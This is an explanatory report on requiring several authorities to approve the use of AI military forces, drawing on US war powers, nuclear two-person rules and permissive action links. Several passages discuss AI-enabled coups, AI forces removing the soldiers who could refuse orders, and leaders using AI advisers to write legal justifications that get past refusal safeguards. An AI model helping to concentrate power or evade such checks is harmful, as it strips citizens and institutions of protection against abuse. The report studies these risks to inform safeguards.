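# Requiring Several Authorities to Approve the Use of AI Military Forces

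## How American military authority is divided, and what multi-party authorization adds

Multi-party authorization requires two or more designated parties to approve an action before it can proceed. Armed forces have long used it to guard nuclear weapons. Some researchers now want to extend it to AI forces, meaning armed drones, vehicles, robots or software agents that carry out military orders with little or no human labour. The machinery itself would keep an AI force idle until several key holders had approved its use. A key holder is any person or office whose approval the system requires, whether given by a metal key, a code or a digital signature.

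Most of the debate concerns the United States, where the Constitution already divides military power among several institutions. A set of keys resembles a technical version of that arrangement, but less closely than it first appears.

### What the Constitution divides

Article I of the Constitution (National Archives transcription) gives Congress the power to declare war, raise and support armies, maintain a navy and make the rules that govern both. It limits army appropriations to two years. Article II makes the president commander in chief. In a passage of *The Federalist* quoted in Justia's *Declaration of War*, Alexander Hamilton described that office as "supreme command and direction" of the forces and considered its powers much weaker than the British king's. The states appoint the officers of the militia, a part-time citizen force that existed alongside the regular army, and train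 it to a standard that Congress sets. The president commands the militia only when it is called into federal service.

The Constitution limits army funding to two years because the founders feared that an army could turn on the population that paid for it. James Madison reasoned that a navy could not, so naval funding has no such limit. Every newly elected House would have to decide whether to keep funding the army. Just Security's *The Constitution’s Forgotten Term Limit on Military Power* (2026) describes how little of this limit survives. In 1904 the solicitor general, Henry Hoyt, issued a three-page opinion that put arms and equipment outside the limit and left essentially only soldiers' pay inside it. In 2025 Congress appropriated $156 billion in military funding for four years. By Just Security's rough estimate, the share of military funding that complies with the clause as originally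 understood fell from 83 to 68 percent.

Congress decides whether there is an army and whether the country is at war, and the president directs the army's operations. Nothing in the Constitution requires generals to wait for Congress to approve a particular attack in a war it has declared. According to House Divided, a history project at Dickinson College, the Framers meant to leave operational control with the president. Requiring the president, Congress and a court to approve an order before an AI force could carry it out would therefore go well beyond the existing division of authority. Lawyers disagree about whether Congress may impose such a requirement.

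### Four kinds of check

People use the word "check" for arrangements that guard against quite different dangers.

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes how two officers in an American missile launch centre must turn their keys at the same moment to launch. This rule protects the country from one officer who panics or turns traitor, but not from a bad order from the top, because both officers serve in the chain of command that sent it.

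The House and the Senate are co-equal authorities. Both must pass a bill before it can become law, and neither can tell the other how to vote. Multi-party authorization that works this way, with approvers who belong to separate authorities and cannot order one another to approve, is called concurrent approval. The approvers' independence matters more than their number, because ten approvers whom the president can dismiss at will add little to the president's own signature.

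Military authority can be divided by letting one body act and giving another the power to veto the action afterward. Congress tried to create such a veto in the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which requires the president to withdraw forces from hostilities after 60 days without authorization, or sooner if both chambers direct it through a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature. The war with Iran, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, has tested both provisions. By CBS News's count, the 60 days ran out on 1 May. The House voted on 3 June to direct a withdrawal, and the Senate followed later that month by 50 votes to 48, the first time both chambers had voted to end the conflict, according to Defense One's *Senate joins House in rebuke of Trump over his war in Iran* (2026). President Trump replied that the measure lacked the force of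 law. By 23 July, American forces had bombed Iran for twelve days in a row, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *House votes to limit Trump on Iran* (2026).

Trump's legal position had some merit. Anderson (2026), in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*, explains that the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can impose new legal obligations only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. Most lawyers conclude that a concurrent resolution cannot compel a withdrawal. The president can therefore veto a binding order to stop, and Congress needs two thirds of each house to override him. Anderson thinks the resolutions still matter because they undercut the executive's claim that Congress has silently accepted presidential war-making, and may make courts more willing to hear a case. Hurowitz (2026), in *Congress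 Failed Again to Stop Trump’s Iran War*, reports that an Iranian American group brought such a case on 24 September, the day the Senate rejected another resolution by 49 votes to 50. Anderson (2026), in *Congress’s Options for Ending the Iran War*, judges that even the Democrats' victory in the November elections created no straightforward way to end the war.

Concurrent approval and a veto after the fact differ in what happens when the approvers deadlock. If war required fresh consent, a deadlocked Senate would prevent it, whereas under the War Powers Resolution a deadlocked Senate lets the war continue. Anyone who designs an approval rule for an AI force must also decide what happens when the approvers fail to agree, and that choice may matter more than the number of approvals required.

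Finally, a country can split its forces among separate commanders, who do not need each other's permission to act. Because no one commands every force, a would-be usurper leading one would have to contend with the others. The Framers created such a split by setting up a militia apart from the standing army, with officers appointed by the states. The Heritage Foundation's *The Armies Clause* outlines this history. However, the Constitution also allows the split to be undone, because calling the militia into federal service puts it under the president's command.

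### The soldiers who can refuse

All of these arrangements depend on people to enforce them. A president who ordered troops to close the Capitol would need officers to pass on the order and many soldiers to carry it out, and any of them could refuse, stall or alert the press. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, calls human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders "a crucial check on power". The paper argues that mature democracies rarely suffer military coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to do the same.

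American service members must obey lawful orders and disobey illegal ones. But according to Knight-Boyle, refusing an order that turns out to be lawful can bring up to five years' confinement in peacetime and up to death in war. Charlie Dunlap, a retired brigadier general and former senior legal adviser to the head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces, said in a broadcast carried by WBGO (2017) that the military presumes orders to be legal unless they are obviously illegal. An order is not illegal merely because it is a bad idea. Dunlap could not recall a patently illegal order in more than three years at the command, even in an exercise. A soldier who is unsure whether an order is legal therefore has strong reasons to comply, and refusal works best against orders that are obviously illegal.

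Refusal also fails often. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups worldwide between 1950 and 2010, and notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. Refusal protects a country when it spreads, or when everyone expects it to.

Senior officials have sometimes tried to organise the refusal of a presidential order in advance. In 1974 the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, alarmed by President Nixon's behaviour, told officers to check with him or the secretary of state before acting on a nuclear order from Nixon. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked officers in the nuclear chain to call him if a nuclear order came in the last days of Trump's first term. Knight-Boyle points out that the officers had no duty to follow these instructions, and that Schlesinger and Milley might not have been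 able to stop a launch even if warned. Such a check depends on who holds the office and whether subordinates cooperate.

An AI force could remove a leader's need for human cooperation. Forethought observes that present-day military AI is designed to follow instructions, leaving human operators responsible for keeping within the law. Without those operators, nobody performs that duty unless it is built into the machines. The machines could be trained to recognise and refuse illegal orders. Forethought favours this in principle but expects commanders to distrust machines that overrule them, and warns that a leader with capable AI advisers could compose legal justifications good enough to get past this safeguard. Much of its argument, published in April 2025, concerns systems far more capable than those of the time and covers several routes to a coup. But even with less advanced systems, reducing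 the number of people an order must pass through leaves fewer who can refuse it.

The power of the purse also weakens under Hoyt's opinion. If the two-year limit covers little besides pay, it constrains an army in proportion to the number of soldiers on the payroll. An AI force consists almost entirely of equipment, so on Hoyt's reading Congress could fund one for a decade in a single vote, and later Congresses would have no regular occasion to reconsider. Just Security lists the army's dependence on human soldiers among the conditions that once made neglect of the clause tolerable, and says these conditions have disappeared or are disappearing.

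If orders no longer depend on soldiers to carry them out, AI military systems could be built to act on an order only when other people also authorize it. Forethought's proposed remedies include requiring approval from several high-ranking officials and possibly giving judges a veto.

### The always/never problem

Any such lock risks blocking a proper order, a problem nuclear planners faced early. They wanted weapons that would always work when properly ordered, even after a surprise attack had killed half the government, and never work otherwise. The tension between these two demands is called the always/never problem. Feaver and Geers (2017), in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add a third demand, that civilians keep tighter control over nuclear weapons than over ordinary ones, and show that measures serving one demand often undermine another.

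The main example is pre-delegation, the practice of authorizing commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they cannot reach the president. President Eisenhower approved such instructions in the 1950s, and between his administration and Gerald Ford's, up to seven senior commanders held this authority. This arrangement kept an enemy from disarming the country by killing the president. But a commander who can issue a valid order alone can also issue an unauthorized one that looks valid to everyone lower in the chain of command. Pre-delegation therefore strengthened the "always" side, the assurance that weapons can be used when authorized, but made the "never" side, the assurance that they won't be used otherwise, depend on those commanders' integrity.

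Multi-party authorization, by contrast, makes a force harder to use. Suppose an order needs three key holders, and each is reachable in time in 95 emergencies out of 100. If their chances are independent, all three will be reachable about 86 times in 100, and the force will be unable to act in roughly one emergency in seven. In return, if each would wrongly approve a bad order one time in ten, all three would do so only one time in a thousand. This protection is the reason to require several approvals, but it too holds only if the mistakes are independent. Three officials who read the same false intelligence report will probably make the same mistake together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several supposedly separate checks at once.

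### Authenticating an order and judging it

The American nuclear system takes great care to authenticate an order, which means establishing that it came from the person entitled to give it and that nobody altered it on the way. Authentication does not test whether the order is lawful or wise. The president has sole authority, the power to order nuclear use without anyone else's consent, and carries a card whose code proves the president's identity to the command centre. The centre then sends out a short coded message, and launch crews compare the codes in it with codes from a locked safe. A crew in an underground bunker learns from the match that the order is authentic, but not why it was given or whether an attack is under way. Knight-Boyle concludes that the crew has no basis for deciding whether the order is lawful. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports the same view from an expert discussion,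 that operators verify who gave the order but not whether it is legal.

Any judgment happens higher up, where officers at the command centre and the head of Strategic Command see the warning data and can question the president. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if he received an unexplained order, he would first ask what was going on. He thought it implausible that these officers would simply carry out an illegal order, but allowed that it was possible in theory. Their duty to refuse applies only to illegal orders and gives them no right to block a lawful one because they think it disastrous.

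Digital signatures would let an AI force authenticate orders at least as well as a launch crew does. A valid signature shows which key signed an order and that the text has not changed since, but not whether the key's holder read the order, believed a lie about it or signed under threat of dismissal. Requiring more signatures creates more opportunities for someone to judge the order, but whether anyone does depends on who holds the keys, what they know and what they risk by withholding approval.

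Nuclear weapons gave a few people control over enormous force decades before AI raised the same possibility, and governments responded with paired keys, coded locks and shared custody. Did those measures constrain the person at the top, or only subordinates? And can any arrangement of keys reproduce a constitutional division of military authority when few soldiers remain who could refuse orders?

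## The two-person rule for launching nuclear missiles

The two-person rule forbids anyone to perform a sensitive act alone or to be alone with sensitive equipment. The United States applies it throughout its nuclear forces. The best-known example is the launch procedure for the Minuteman III, the country's land-based intercontinental missile. Stars and Stripes (2025) puts the arsenal at 400 missiles, spread across Wyoming, Montana and North Dakota.

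Parts of the procedure are secret. Public descriptions come from museums, Air Force publicists, retired crew members and critics, who agree on the outline but not on every detail.

### From the order to the launch command

*US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005) describes a Minuteman squadron as 50 missiles in five groups of ten. Two officers, a commander and a deputy, are on duty in each group's own underground launch centre, several miles from the silos.

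An order arrives as a coded message. To check it, the officers open a safe that neither can open alone, which holds the launch keys and sealed packets of codes called authenticators. *how to launch nuclear missile* (2014), a blog post that credits a retired lieutenant colonel and is a weak source, says crews cracked open the authenticators and compared the codes inside with those in the message. If the codes differed, the crew asked for a rebroadcast and did not turn the keys until the mismatch was resolved. According to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, the commander also reads the message aloud while the deputy repeats it character by character, so each can catch the other's misreadings.

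The crew next enters an unlock code that came with the order. An Air Force major quoted by Wiese, in *The myth of the big red button*, compares this step to cocking a pistol. Crews needed no such code from outside before 1977, according to Blair (2014), in *Mad Fiction*. (In a later paper, Blair (2015) maintains that the lock had until then been set to eight zeros, which the Air Force denies.)

Finally, both officers act at the same moment. In older centres each turned a key, and the two switches were 12 feet apart so that one person could not reach both. At the consoles the Air Force installed in the 1990s, the officers sit side by side. Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)* explains that the crew must operate one launch switch and three "cooperative" switches together, which takes four hands.

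### The second launch centre

All this produces only a "launch vote". "One crew can't launch by themselves," the major told Wiese. The missiles normally need a second vote, from another launch centre or from a command aircraft.

Blair, who served in the unit that flew the Strategic Air Command's airborne command post, describes an exception. A single vote starts a timer, and when it runs out at least 30 minutes later, all 50 missiles in the squadron launch unless another crew has vetoed the launch. Elliott gives the delay as several hours. The exception allows a lone surviving crew to carry out an order after an attack has destroyed the other four centres. It also means that protection against a rogue crew depends on another crew noticing and vetoing the launch in time.

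Launch crews can quickly object to a launch. Cannon (2018), in *Launch Control Equipment Building and Launch Control Center Walk-Through Description*, recalls an "inhibit" switch on the same panel as the launch switch. The panel had a plastic cover to prevent accidents, but crews normally left it open because a safety rule required instant access to the inhibit switch.

According to Wiese, the veto is also limited, because several centres acting together can override one that tries to block an authorized launch. The system therefore addresses both sides of the always/never problem, since two rogue officers cannot launch while other crews are alert, and two reluctant officers cannot stop a launch that the other crews support.

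### Submarines

A missile submarine has no neighbouring launch centre to confirm or veto a launch, so its procedure divides the work among the people on board. Officers compare the order with codes from a safe that takes two keys to open. According to *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020), two senior officers must then take the firing key from a safe. Elliott describes another safe, controlled by the weapons officer, that holds the trigger. Much of the crew must also help bring the submarine to the right depth, attitude and speed. Blair and colleagues estimate that the whole process takes 15 to 20 minutes, compared with two to seven for a Minuteman crew.

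One officer could hardly launch without the others' help, but accounts differ on whether the whole crew could launch without an order. Elliott (2005) thought it could, because no code from outside was strictly necessary. Blair and colleagues (2020) say that crews lack the unlock codes until an order supplies them. If the later account is right, even a unanimous crew would need codes from ashore.

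According to Blair, a classified Pentagon investigation in the 1990s found that hackers could have taken over the main radio station that sent launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. Having more officers on board would not have fixed this weakness, because they would all have judged the same false message. The Navy evidently did not think that comparing codes was enough, and changed its procedures so that crews would not immediately carry out an unexpected order. The Air Force did not give Minuteman crews the same instruction, because a delay during a surprise attack might let the enemy destroy the missiles in their silos.

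The controls on both forces also loosen after a first strike. Blair and colleagues note that a president who expects to lose contact with the military has reason to release a universal unlock code with the first order, so that commanders can respond to whatever happens next. Every crew would then hold the codes for all its weapons. In a Minuteman squadron, where ten officers control 50 missiles, four of them could cast the two votes needed for a further launch that the president had not ordered. Replacing the codes often takes a full day at a missile base, and some submarines need days or weeks to return to port.

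### Competence, company and screening

A second person offers little protection if that person cannot tell when the first is doing something wrong. The U.S. Air Force therefore required, in a 2013 instruction, that each member of a two-person team know the nuclear safety and security rules for the task and be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". The Air Force replaced that instruction and several others with its *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020).

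The Air Force also designates no-lone zones, areas where nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or a critical component. A lone person with the opportunity to tamper breaks the rule, even without touching anything. The President and the Bomb's *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* notes an exception for emergencies that immediately threaten people or the security of a weapon. War exercises do not count as emergencies. No-lone zones make it much harder for one insider to tamper secretly, but they don't prevent two insiders from doing so together.

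To reduce that risk, the Personnel Reliability Program screens everyone who works with nuclear weapons for mental, physical and personal fitness. Wiese explains that it excludes people who might launch without an order and people who might not turn their keys when ordered. The Air Force wanted both kinds of reliability from the start. The National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile Historic Resource Study* quotes a 1963 magazine article that described the ideal officer as someone who would fire in the chaos of nuclear combat "and not before". This screening makes a rogue launch less likely, but it also removes some of the people most likely to refuse a bad order.

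Separate keys also don't make the two officers fully independent. The computer scientist Matt Blaze, writing about the older Titan II missile, suggests that close co-workers may share temptations and irrationalities. The Air Force presumably accepted this because launching a missile takes fast teamwork.

### How crews have kept the rule

Launch crews have sometimes neglected these precautions. One officer may sleep during a shift, but only while the centre's blast door is shut, because an intruder who came through an open door would face only one waking officer. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny* reports two cases in 2013, at Minot in North Dakota and Malmstrom in Montana, in which crews left the door open while one officer slept. The Air Force punished all four officers. Elliott, drawing on Blair's earlier work, notes that the Air Force once allowed as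 many as eight visitors into a centre with a crew of two, who could hardly have stopped the visitors from seizing it. Security has since improved.

Working in pairs also cannot stop one officer from giving away secrets that thousands of others rely on. Christopher Cooke, a deputy commander of a Titan II crew, passed information about launch codes and attack options to the Soviet Union. Blair writes that the damage went far beyond Titan II because the rest of the nuclear force used the same codes and options.

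Stories that a single officer could have turned both keys remain unproven. Nuclear Companion, an enthusiasts' website, says that the Air Force modified its launch centres in the mid-1970s partly to prevent "the remote possibility" of an unauthorized launch by one crew member, which implies that the possibility had existed. It does not explain how one person could have reached both keys. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* says that no single person could turn both, but the only reason it gives is that the keys were 12 feet apart. Even if one officer had turned both keys, this would have produced only one launch vote.

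### Six warheads nobody missed

The best-documented failure took place on an airfield in August 2007, when the Air Force lost track of six nuclear warheads for more than 36 hours. Senator Carl Levin opened the hearing recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008) by saying that no breach of nuclear procedures on this scale had happened before.

Minot Air Force Base was sending cruise missiles to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana for retirement. Its crews had already shipped more than 200, each with a dummy in place of its warhead. The missiles hung in groups of six from racks called pylons, and a B-52 bomber carried one pylon under each wing. Shortly before the flight planned for 30 August, Minot's munitions staff decided to swap one of the two scheduled pylons for another. They entered the change in one set of planning documents but not in another.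 *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), from the Pentagon's Defense Science Board advisory panel, and *Misplaced Nukes* (2017), from Air & Space Forces Magazine, differ on which documents were out of date. Both report that a crew went to collect a pylon that nobody had prepared, with nuclear warheads still in its six missiles.

Several checks should have caught the mistake. On the morning of 29 August, the team that opened the storage bunker was supposed to verify the status of every missile inside before any other work began. This should take about 45 minutes, but the team did not do it properly. The towing crew began hooking up its trailer during the inspection, a shortcut that had become routine. Each missile had a small window through which an airman with a flashlight could see whether the warhead was real. One airman checked the correctly prepared pylon this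 way, then asked a colleague standing beside the other pylon if it was "good to go". The colleague said yes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The towing crew left without verifying the missiles.

Staff at Minot's munitions control centre then failed to consult a database that would have shown the pylon was unprepared. According to Levin's account, which an Air Force general at the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing called "pretty accurate", a deputy maintenance chief noticed that the pylon numbers did not match but never told a supervisor. The bomber's radar navigator, who was responsible for the last check, was supposed to examine all twelve missiles but looked at only one on the right wing, while the nuclear warheads were on the left.

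According to a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the Sun Journal, crews finished loading the B-52 at 5:12 p.m., and it stood at Minot for more than 15 hours without the special guard that nuclear weapons require. A flight officer signed a manifest that listed twelve unarmed missiles. The bomber flew to Louisiana, landed at 11:23 a.m. on 30 August and stood for another nine hours without a special guard. That evening a Barksdale crew came to unload it. They were the first to carry out the check properly, and when they looked through the windows they found the warheads.

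The checks at Minot all failed for the same reasons: everyone expected dummy warheads, and each crew could assume that an earlier one had looked. The political scientist Scott Sagan has studied this hazard of redundancy, in which each checker relies on the others.

The procedures had also weakened over the years. The Defense Science Board found that crews had dropped steps to save time, without review by anyone above the wing, the unit that runs a base's bombers. Placards and orange cones had once marked pylons that were safe to move, but by 2007 Minot used a single sheet of paper. Crews handling bomber weapons no longer had to sign a form with the missiles' serial numbers at each handover, because the Air Force had abolished it for those weapons while keeping it for the warheads of intercontinental missiles. Some airmen did not think an instruction to "verify" a payload required them to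 look at it.

Inspectors noticed none of this and gave Minot high marks in 2006. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Safety and the Saga About the Missing Bent Spear* blames a system in which the military manages itself without independent oversight.

An Air Force investigator told the Senate Armed Services Committee that about 25 people had failed to do their duty. The Air Force removed seven leaders from their posts and temporarily barred 90 people from nuclear work. In June 2008 the defense secretary, Robert Gates, asked for the resignations of the Air Force's civilian head and its top general, citing this incident and a mistaken shipment of missile parts to Taiwan. The investigation found that the B-52's crew could not have armed or launched the missiles. The risks were theft or a crash that scattered radioactive material.

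### Two officers, one chain of command

At Minot, a group failed to carry out its checks, but a launch crew could also perform every check perfectly and still carry out a disastrous order. In 1979, as Blair recounts, a forgotten computer tape that simulated a full-scale Soviet attack fed false warnings to all the major nuclear command centres. Nobody ordered a launch. But if the president had believed the warning and ordered one, the codes would have matched, the two officers in each launch centre would have agreed that the order was authentic, and a second centre would have confirmed it. The Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering, who had asked how a launch officer could know that an order came from a sane president.

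Officers can still refuse to turn their keys, but two willing crews out of five are enough to launch a squadron's missiles. Wiese adds that an aircraft could launch the missiles by radio if somebody compromised every crew in a missile complex. The Air Force presents the aircraft as a safeguard against traitors, but it would work just as well against crews who refused because they thought the order illegal.

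The second launch centre and the aircraft's crew belong to the same chain of command as the two officers. Involving them divides the act of launching among more people but does not divide the authority to order it. Requiring two officers to turn keys before an AI force could act would have the same limit, however carefully they checked each order.

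## Permissive action links: code locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a device in a nuclear weapon that blocks arming until someone enters the correct code. The two-person rule works only if the people beside the weapon follow it. Engineers designed the PAL in case those people break the rule, so someone elsewhere keeps the code.

Early American bombs had a cruder form of the same protection. Their crews kept the nuclear material in a separate capsule and inserted it during the flight, as Elliott describes. In 1957 the United States switched to sealed weapons that needed no assembly, so anyone who got hold of one had all its parts.

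### The inspection of 1960

By then, many American nuclear weapons were on allied airfields. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004), a set of slides in which a computer scientist reconstructs the history from public documents, links this to American fear of a Soviet armoured invasion of Western Europe. Keeping an army there large enough to stop one was politically impossible, so the United States relied on nuclear weapons, some of which allied forces were to deliver. Under American law, only the president could decide to use them.

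In November and December 1960, members and staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the bases with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Garwin (2015) recounts what they found in *Harold M. Agnew*. In Germany, fighters loaded with American bombs stood ready for immediate take-off. The ally owned the aircraft and supplied the pilot. A single American soldier with an automatic rifle stood at the end of the runway to shoot if a pilot tried to leave in a loaded plane. The inspectors also found a bomb whose safety wire someone had pulled out and only partly replaced, which made a nuclear explosion in a hard landing much more likely.

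Agnew took the problem to Donald Cotter, who managed work on that type of bomb at Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons. They proposed a coded lock for every nuclear weapon on foreign soil. Fred Iklé of the RAND Corporation had called for such a lock in 1958, though Agnew learned this only in 2012. Chet Holifield, a congressman on the committee, arranged for Agnew to meet Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser. Wiesner, Garwin and an assistant then hurried the idea through the White House, so Garwin's memoir is partly a participant's account.

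Kennedy was worried enough to stop sending weapons to the allies until plans for the locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive, a research library at George Washington University.

### Kennedy's order

National Security Action Memorandum 160, dated 6 June 1962, committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those in American hands. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains both the order and the paper in which Wiesner set out the choices. Wiesner listed four purposes that a lock might serve, in rising order of technical difficulty:

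- stopping one deranged individual;
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
- preventing unauthorized use by American or allied troops in a crisis or a battle;
- making a weapon useless to a group or a foreign power that seized it.

Wiesner thought existing precautions already gave some protection against a deranged individual. Making seized weapons useless would require further research, because a weapon would have to destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock.

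Kennedy chose the widest of Wiesner's five options, at an estimated cost of about $23 million, with installation complete by August 1964. Garwin recalls a later calculation of $140 million, or $20,000 for each of 7,000 weapons. In March 1963 the US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put the work ahead of almost everything else. Even so, the locks spread slowly. Bellovin reports that some American weapons in Greece or Turkey had no locks in 1974, and that as late as 1981 half of all PALs were mechanical combination locks, which Wiesner had proposed as a stopgap.

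### Why the military objected

According to Bellovin, American officers resented the suggestion that anyone needed to lock them out of their own weapons, and feared that the locks would make the weapons less reliable. Colleagues in the Defense Department urged Agnew to become scientific adviser to NATO's supreme commander in Paris, partly to overcome strong opposition within the alliance.

The device's original name added to the objections to it. Garwin says that it was first called the "preventive action link" and that changing "preventive" to "permissive" largely resolved them. Bellovin gives the original word as "prohibited", and a letter from the Joint Committee, held by the National Security Archive, uses "prescribed".

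The milder name is unlikely to have been enough by itself, and Garwin and Bellovin both describe a practical benefit as well. Commanders could spread locked weapons more widely and move them closer to the front, because a captured bomb would be of little use to the Soviet Union. The locks made each weapon safer, but they also made it easier to put more weapons within an enemy's reach. An approval lock on an AI force could have a similar effect, because governments will deploy a force more readily if they believe nobody can misuse it.

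Wiesner answered that the devices were too simple to make the weapons less reliable. But a weapon would not work if its code failed to arrive. Wiesner called this "a communication and management problem", which could be simple or complex depending on who held the code.

### From combination locks to microprocessors

The detailed design of PALs is secret, but their general development is publicly documented. The oldest were three-digit mechanical combination locks. A later version had four digits so that two people could each know half of the combination and neither could open the lock alone, which is a very simple form of multi-party authorization.

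Coded electromechanical switches came next. In the version Garwin describes, the pilot entered a code on the way to the target, at first four digits long and later six. This addressed the problem Agnew had seen in Germany, because a pilot who took off without orders could not have set off a nuclear explosion.

Newer PALs contain a microprocessor and take codes of six or twelve digits. According to Bellovin, they accept several kinds of code. Some arm particular groups of weapons, so headquarters can release one group and keep the rest locked. Others disarm a weapon, test the lock or change its code. Elliott says the PAL on the B83 bomb can also destroy vital components to prevent unauthorized use.

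Early combination locks allowed any number of guesses, but a modern PAL disables the weapon after too many wrong ones, and only a factory can restore it. Because guesses are limited, a short code is enough. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so if a lock allowed ten guesses (the real number is not public), a thief would have one chance in 100,000 of opening it.

A code protects a weapon only if no one can bypass the lock, so designers put the PAL deep inside the weapon and later surrounded the sensitive parts with a skin that detects tampering. Bypassing the lock then amounts to taking the weapon apart and rebuilding it, which a weapons designer quoted by Bellovin described as very difficult.

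Bellovin never had a security clearance, and much of this reconstruction is inference. Published sources support the code lengths, the limit on guesses and the variety of codes, but contain only hints about how the lock acts on the weapon. Bellovin's main hypothesis is that the lock interrupts an electrical path that every detonation needs. A more speculative one is that some of the weapon's internal instructions are encrypted and unreadable without the code. Bellovin reports that bypassing early PALs was difficult but possible, and that the newest type appears to resist bypass. However, Bellovin concludes by admitting to knowing nothing definite about how PALs work.

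Bellovin draws a general rule for computer security that does not depend on these details. A designer should find the one path that every use of a system must take, and block that path. The designer should also keep the secret out of the device, so that someone who captures and studies one device cannot work out how to open the others.

PALs may also have led to the invention of public-key cryptography, the mathematics behind digital signatures. At a colloquium in the 1990s, a retired chief cryptographer of the National Security Agency, the American codebreaking and code-making service, said that Kennedy's order had led the agency to invent it in the 1960s, before its publicly known discovery in the 1970s. Bellovin looked for proof in the order and elsewhere but found none. He suggests that the agency may have needed a way to prove who had sent an arming code. Engineers built a prototype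 PAL based on public-key cryptography in the late 1980s, but the United States never deployed it.

### Who holds the code

Wiesner's paper for the White House said that the numbers "could be held at any echelon of command". If circumstances required, the American officer guarding a weapon could have them. The weapon would then be as ready for use as it was before the lock was fitted, and control over it would be as weak. The same lock could therefore enforce strict presidential control or almost none, depending on who held the numbers, and this could be changed later without altering the weapon.

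A memorandum in the National Security Archive, apparently from General Maxwell Taylor, lists what designers needed to know, including where in the chain of command the code would be held.

Elliott points out that either choice carries a risk. If one headquarters keeps all the codes, an enemy can make the whole arsenal useless by destroying that headquarters or cutting its communications. The further down the chain of command the codes go, the more likely it is that someone will leak or misuse them. This is the same always/never problem, which the lock does not solve.

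In the United States, the military holds the codes. The president's own codes do not unlock any weapons, and Bellovin says that air bases keep PAL codes in encrypted form. Air Force Global Strike Command says that the National Security Agency and Strategic Command supply the codes needed to enable and launch the Minuteman III missile.

A PAL unlocks for anyone who enters the correct code. It keeps a pilot or a guard from using a weapon that headquarters has not released, but it cannot stop headquarters from releasing one improperly. It also does not limit the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike. Congress pressed hard for PALs but never asked to hold a code itself.

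### Eight zeros

The best-known story about these locks concerns the Minuteman missile. Kennedy's order covered weapons assigned to NATO, which excluded the Minuteman missiles in the American West. The US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) shows that in August 1963 the government was still waiting for a feasibility study before deciding whether to fit them with PALs. Robert McNamara, defense secretary for most of the 1960s, later said he had personally made sure the missiles got their locks.

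In January 2004 Bruce Blair, who had been a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, told McNamara that the locks had existed but everyone knew the combination. McNamara replied, "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged." According to *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004), the Strategic Air Command, which ran the country's bombers and land-based missiles, had set the locks to eight zeros because it worried less about an unauthorized launch than about the locks delaying an authorized one. Crews had to check, as part of their launch checklist, that nobody had accidentally dialled in any digit other than zero.

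When the House Armed Services Committee asked about this, the Air Force replied that "a code consisting of eight zeros has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Blair answered the following year with the Air Force's own manuals. The 1973 manual shows a launch-centre panel with eight numbered wheels, which under normal conditions "will be set at 00000000". To unlock the missiles, a crew member turned a switch beside the wheels, and the checklist had no step for entering a code. That step first appears in the March 1978 manual, after the Strategic Air Command had installed new panels. Blair complains that the Air Force showed Congress the new panel without mentioning the change.

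The strongest evidence comes from the Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which Blair quotes. It describes a programme to remove "the launch enable code" from the launch centres and send it with the launch order instead. Before that change, crews must therefore have had the code, or a switch that supplied it, within reach.

Both accounts of the zeros may still be literally true. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available to the next panel. Perhaps the equipment sent the missiles a real code, and the zeros were only the setting that let the crew release it. Even so, the crew already had everything needed to open the lock, so the protection against an unauthorized launch came from the two-person rule and the other crews' power to veto.

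It is also doubtful that this lock was a PAL. It blocked the command to launch, whereas a PAL blocks the arming of the warhead. Elliott notes that eight digits fit none of the usual PAL categories and that some writers call the locks on silo-based missiles "permissive enable links". Bellovin likewise mentions "use control systems" alongside PALs on these missiles in his slides, and calls the eight zeros a launch code. The popular version, in which the Air Force sabotaged the PALs that Kennedy had ordered, is therefore wrong on two points. But the Air Force did operate a lock for years with a code that was not secret, and the defense secretary who thought the lock essential did not know this.

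The Air Force may have changed the system in 1977 for its own reasons. Blair had spent years urging it to activate the locks, warning that terrorists might seize a launch centre. But according to the official history, the Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, who would be on duty more often and need to sleep during their shifts. Removing the code made the lock effective, so the Air Force could relax a rule that depended on people and let one officer stay awake alone.

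### Submarines and British weapons

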